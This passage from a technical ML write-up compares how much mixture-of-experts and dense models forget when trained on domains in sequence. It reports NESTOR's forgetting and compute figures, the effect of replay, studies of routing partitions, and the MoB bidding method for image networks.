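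| Average forgetting, compared with the ordinary mixture of experts | No replay | 25% replay |
|---|---|---|
| NESTOR | 3% less | 5% less |
| Dense model | 21% more | 13% more |

Having experts at all mattered more than giving them separate attention, and replay mattered more than either. When replayed old text made up 25% of the data, forgetting fell by about 70% in all three models, but they learned roughly 6% less about the new domain. The data changed only once in each run, so these runs don't test whether small differences add up over many stages.

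NESTOR's stronger advantage is in computation. At four sizes, from 100 million to 1 billion active parameters, an ordinary mixture of experts would need an estimated 1.13 to 1.29 times as much training compute as NESTOR to reach the same loss on new text, and a dense model would need 3.1 to 4.1 times as much. A developer might therefore adopt such columns for efficiency and also get slightly less forgetting, much as happened with experts.

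### Does staged training sharpen the partition?

These experiments show little sign that training in stages sharpens a partition by itself. Morrison and colleagues assigned each expert its domain. NESTOR's columns are part of its design, and its routers learned to use them in pretraining, then stayed frozen while the domains changed.

Xie and colleagues tracked the partition during sequential training by measuring how evenly the router used the experts. With ordinary training, the score was 0.934 on the first task and 0.956 on the eighth, so routing became no more selective. They then added a rule that, during each task, switched off experts that the task rarely used but earlier tasks had relied on. With the rule, the score fell from 0.905 to 0.478. Part of this drop follows directly from the rule, since a switched-off expert receives no tokens.

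When they retrained a router for the science questions using experts from later stages, it tended to concentrate on fewer of them, which might suggest some sharpening without such a rule. But accuracy also fell, so the later tasks had probably made some experts less useful for science questions without leaving those questions a protected set of experts.

*MoB* (Vyas, 2025) got experts to specialize during sequential training by taking forgetting into account when choosing which expert to train. The experts were four small image networks, which learned ten handwritten digits, two at a time. For each batch, a network's bid was its current loss plus an estimate of how much old knowledge it could forget. Only the network with the lowest bid trained on that batch.

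This system reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 46.2% when batches went to networks at random. With an ordinary learned gate, accuracy was 19.5%, about what a system would score if it retained only the last of the five pairs. Calculating a bid requires the correct answer, which isn't available once the system is in use. As in the experiments with outer training loops, specialization came from a training signal that penalized forgetting.
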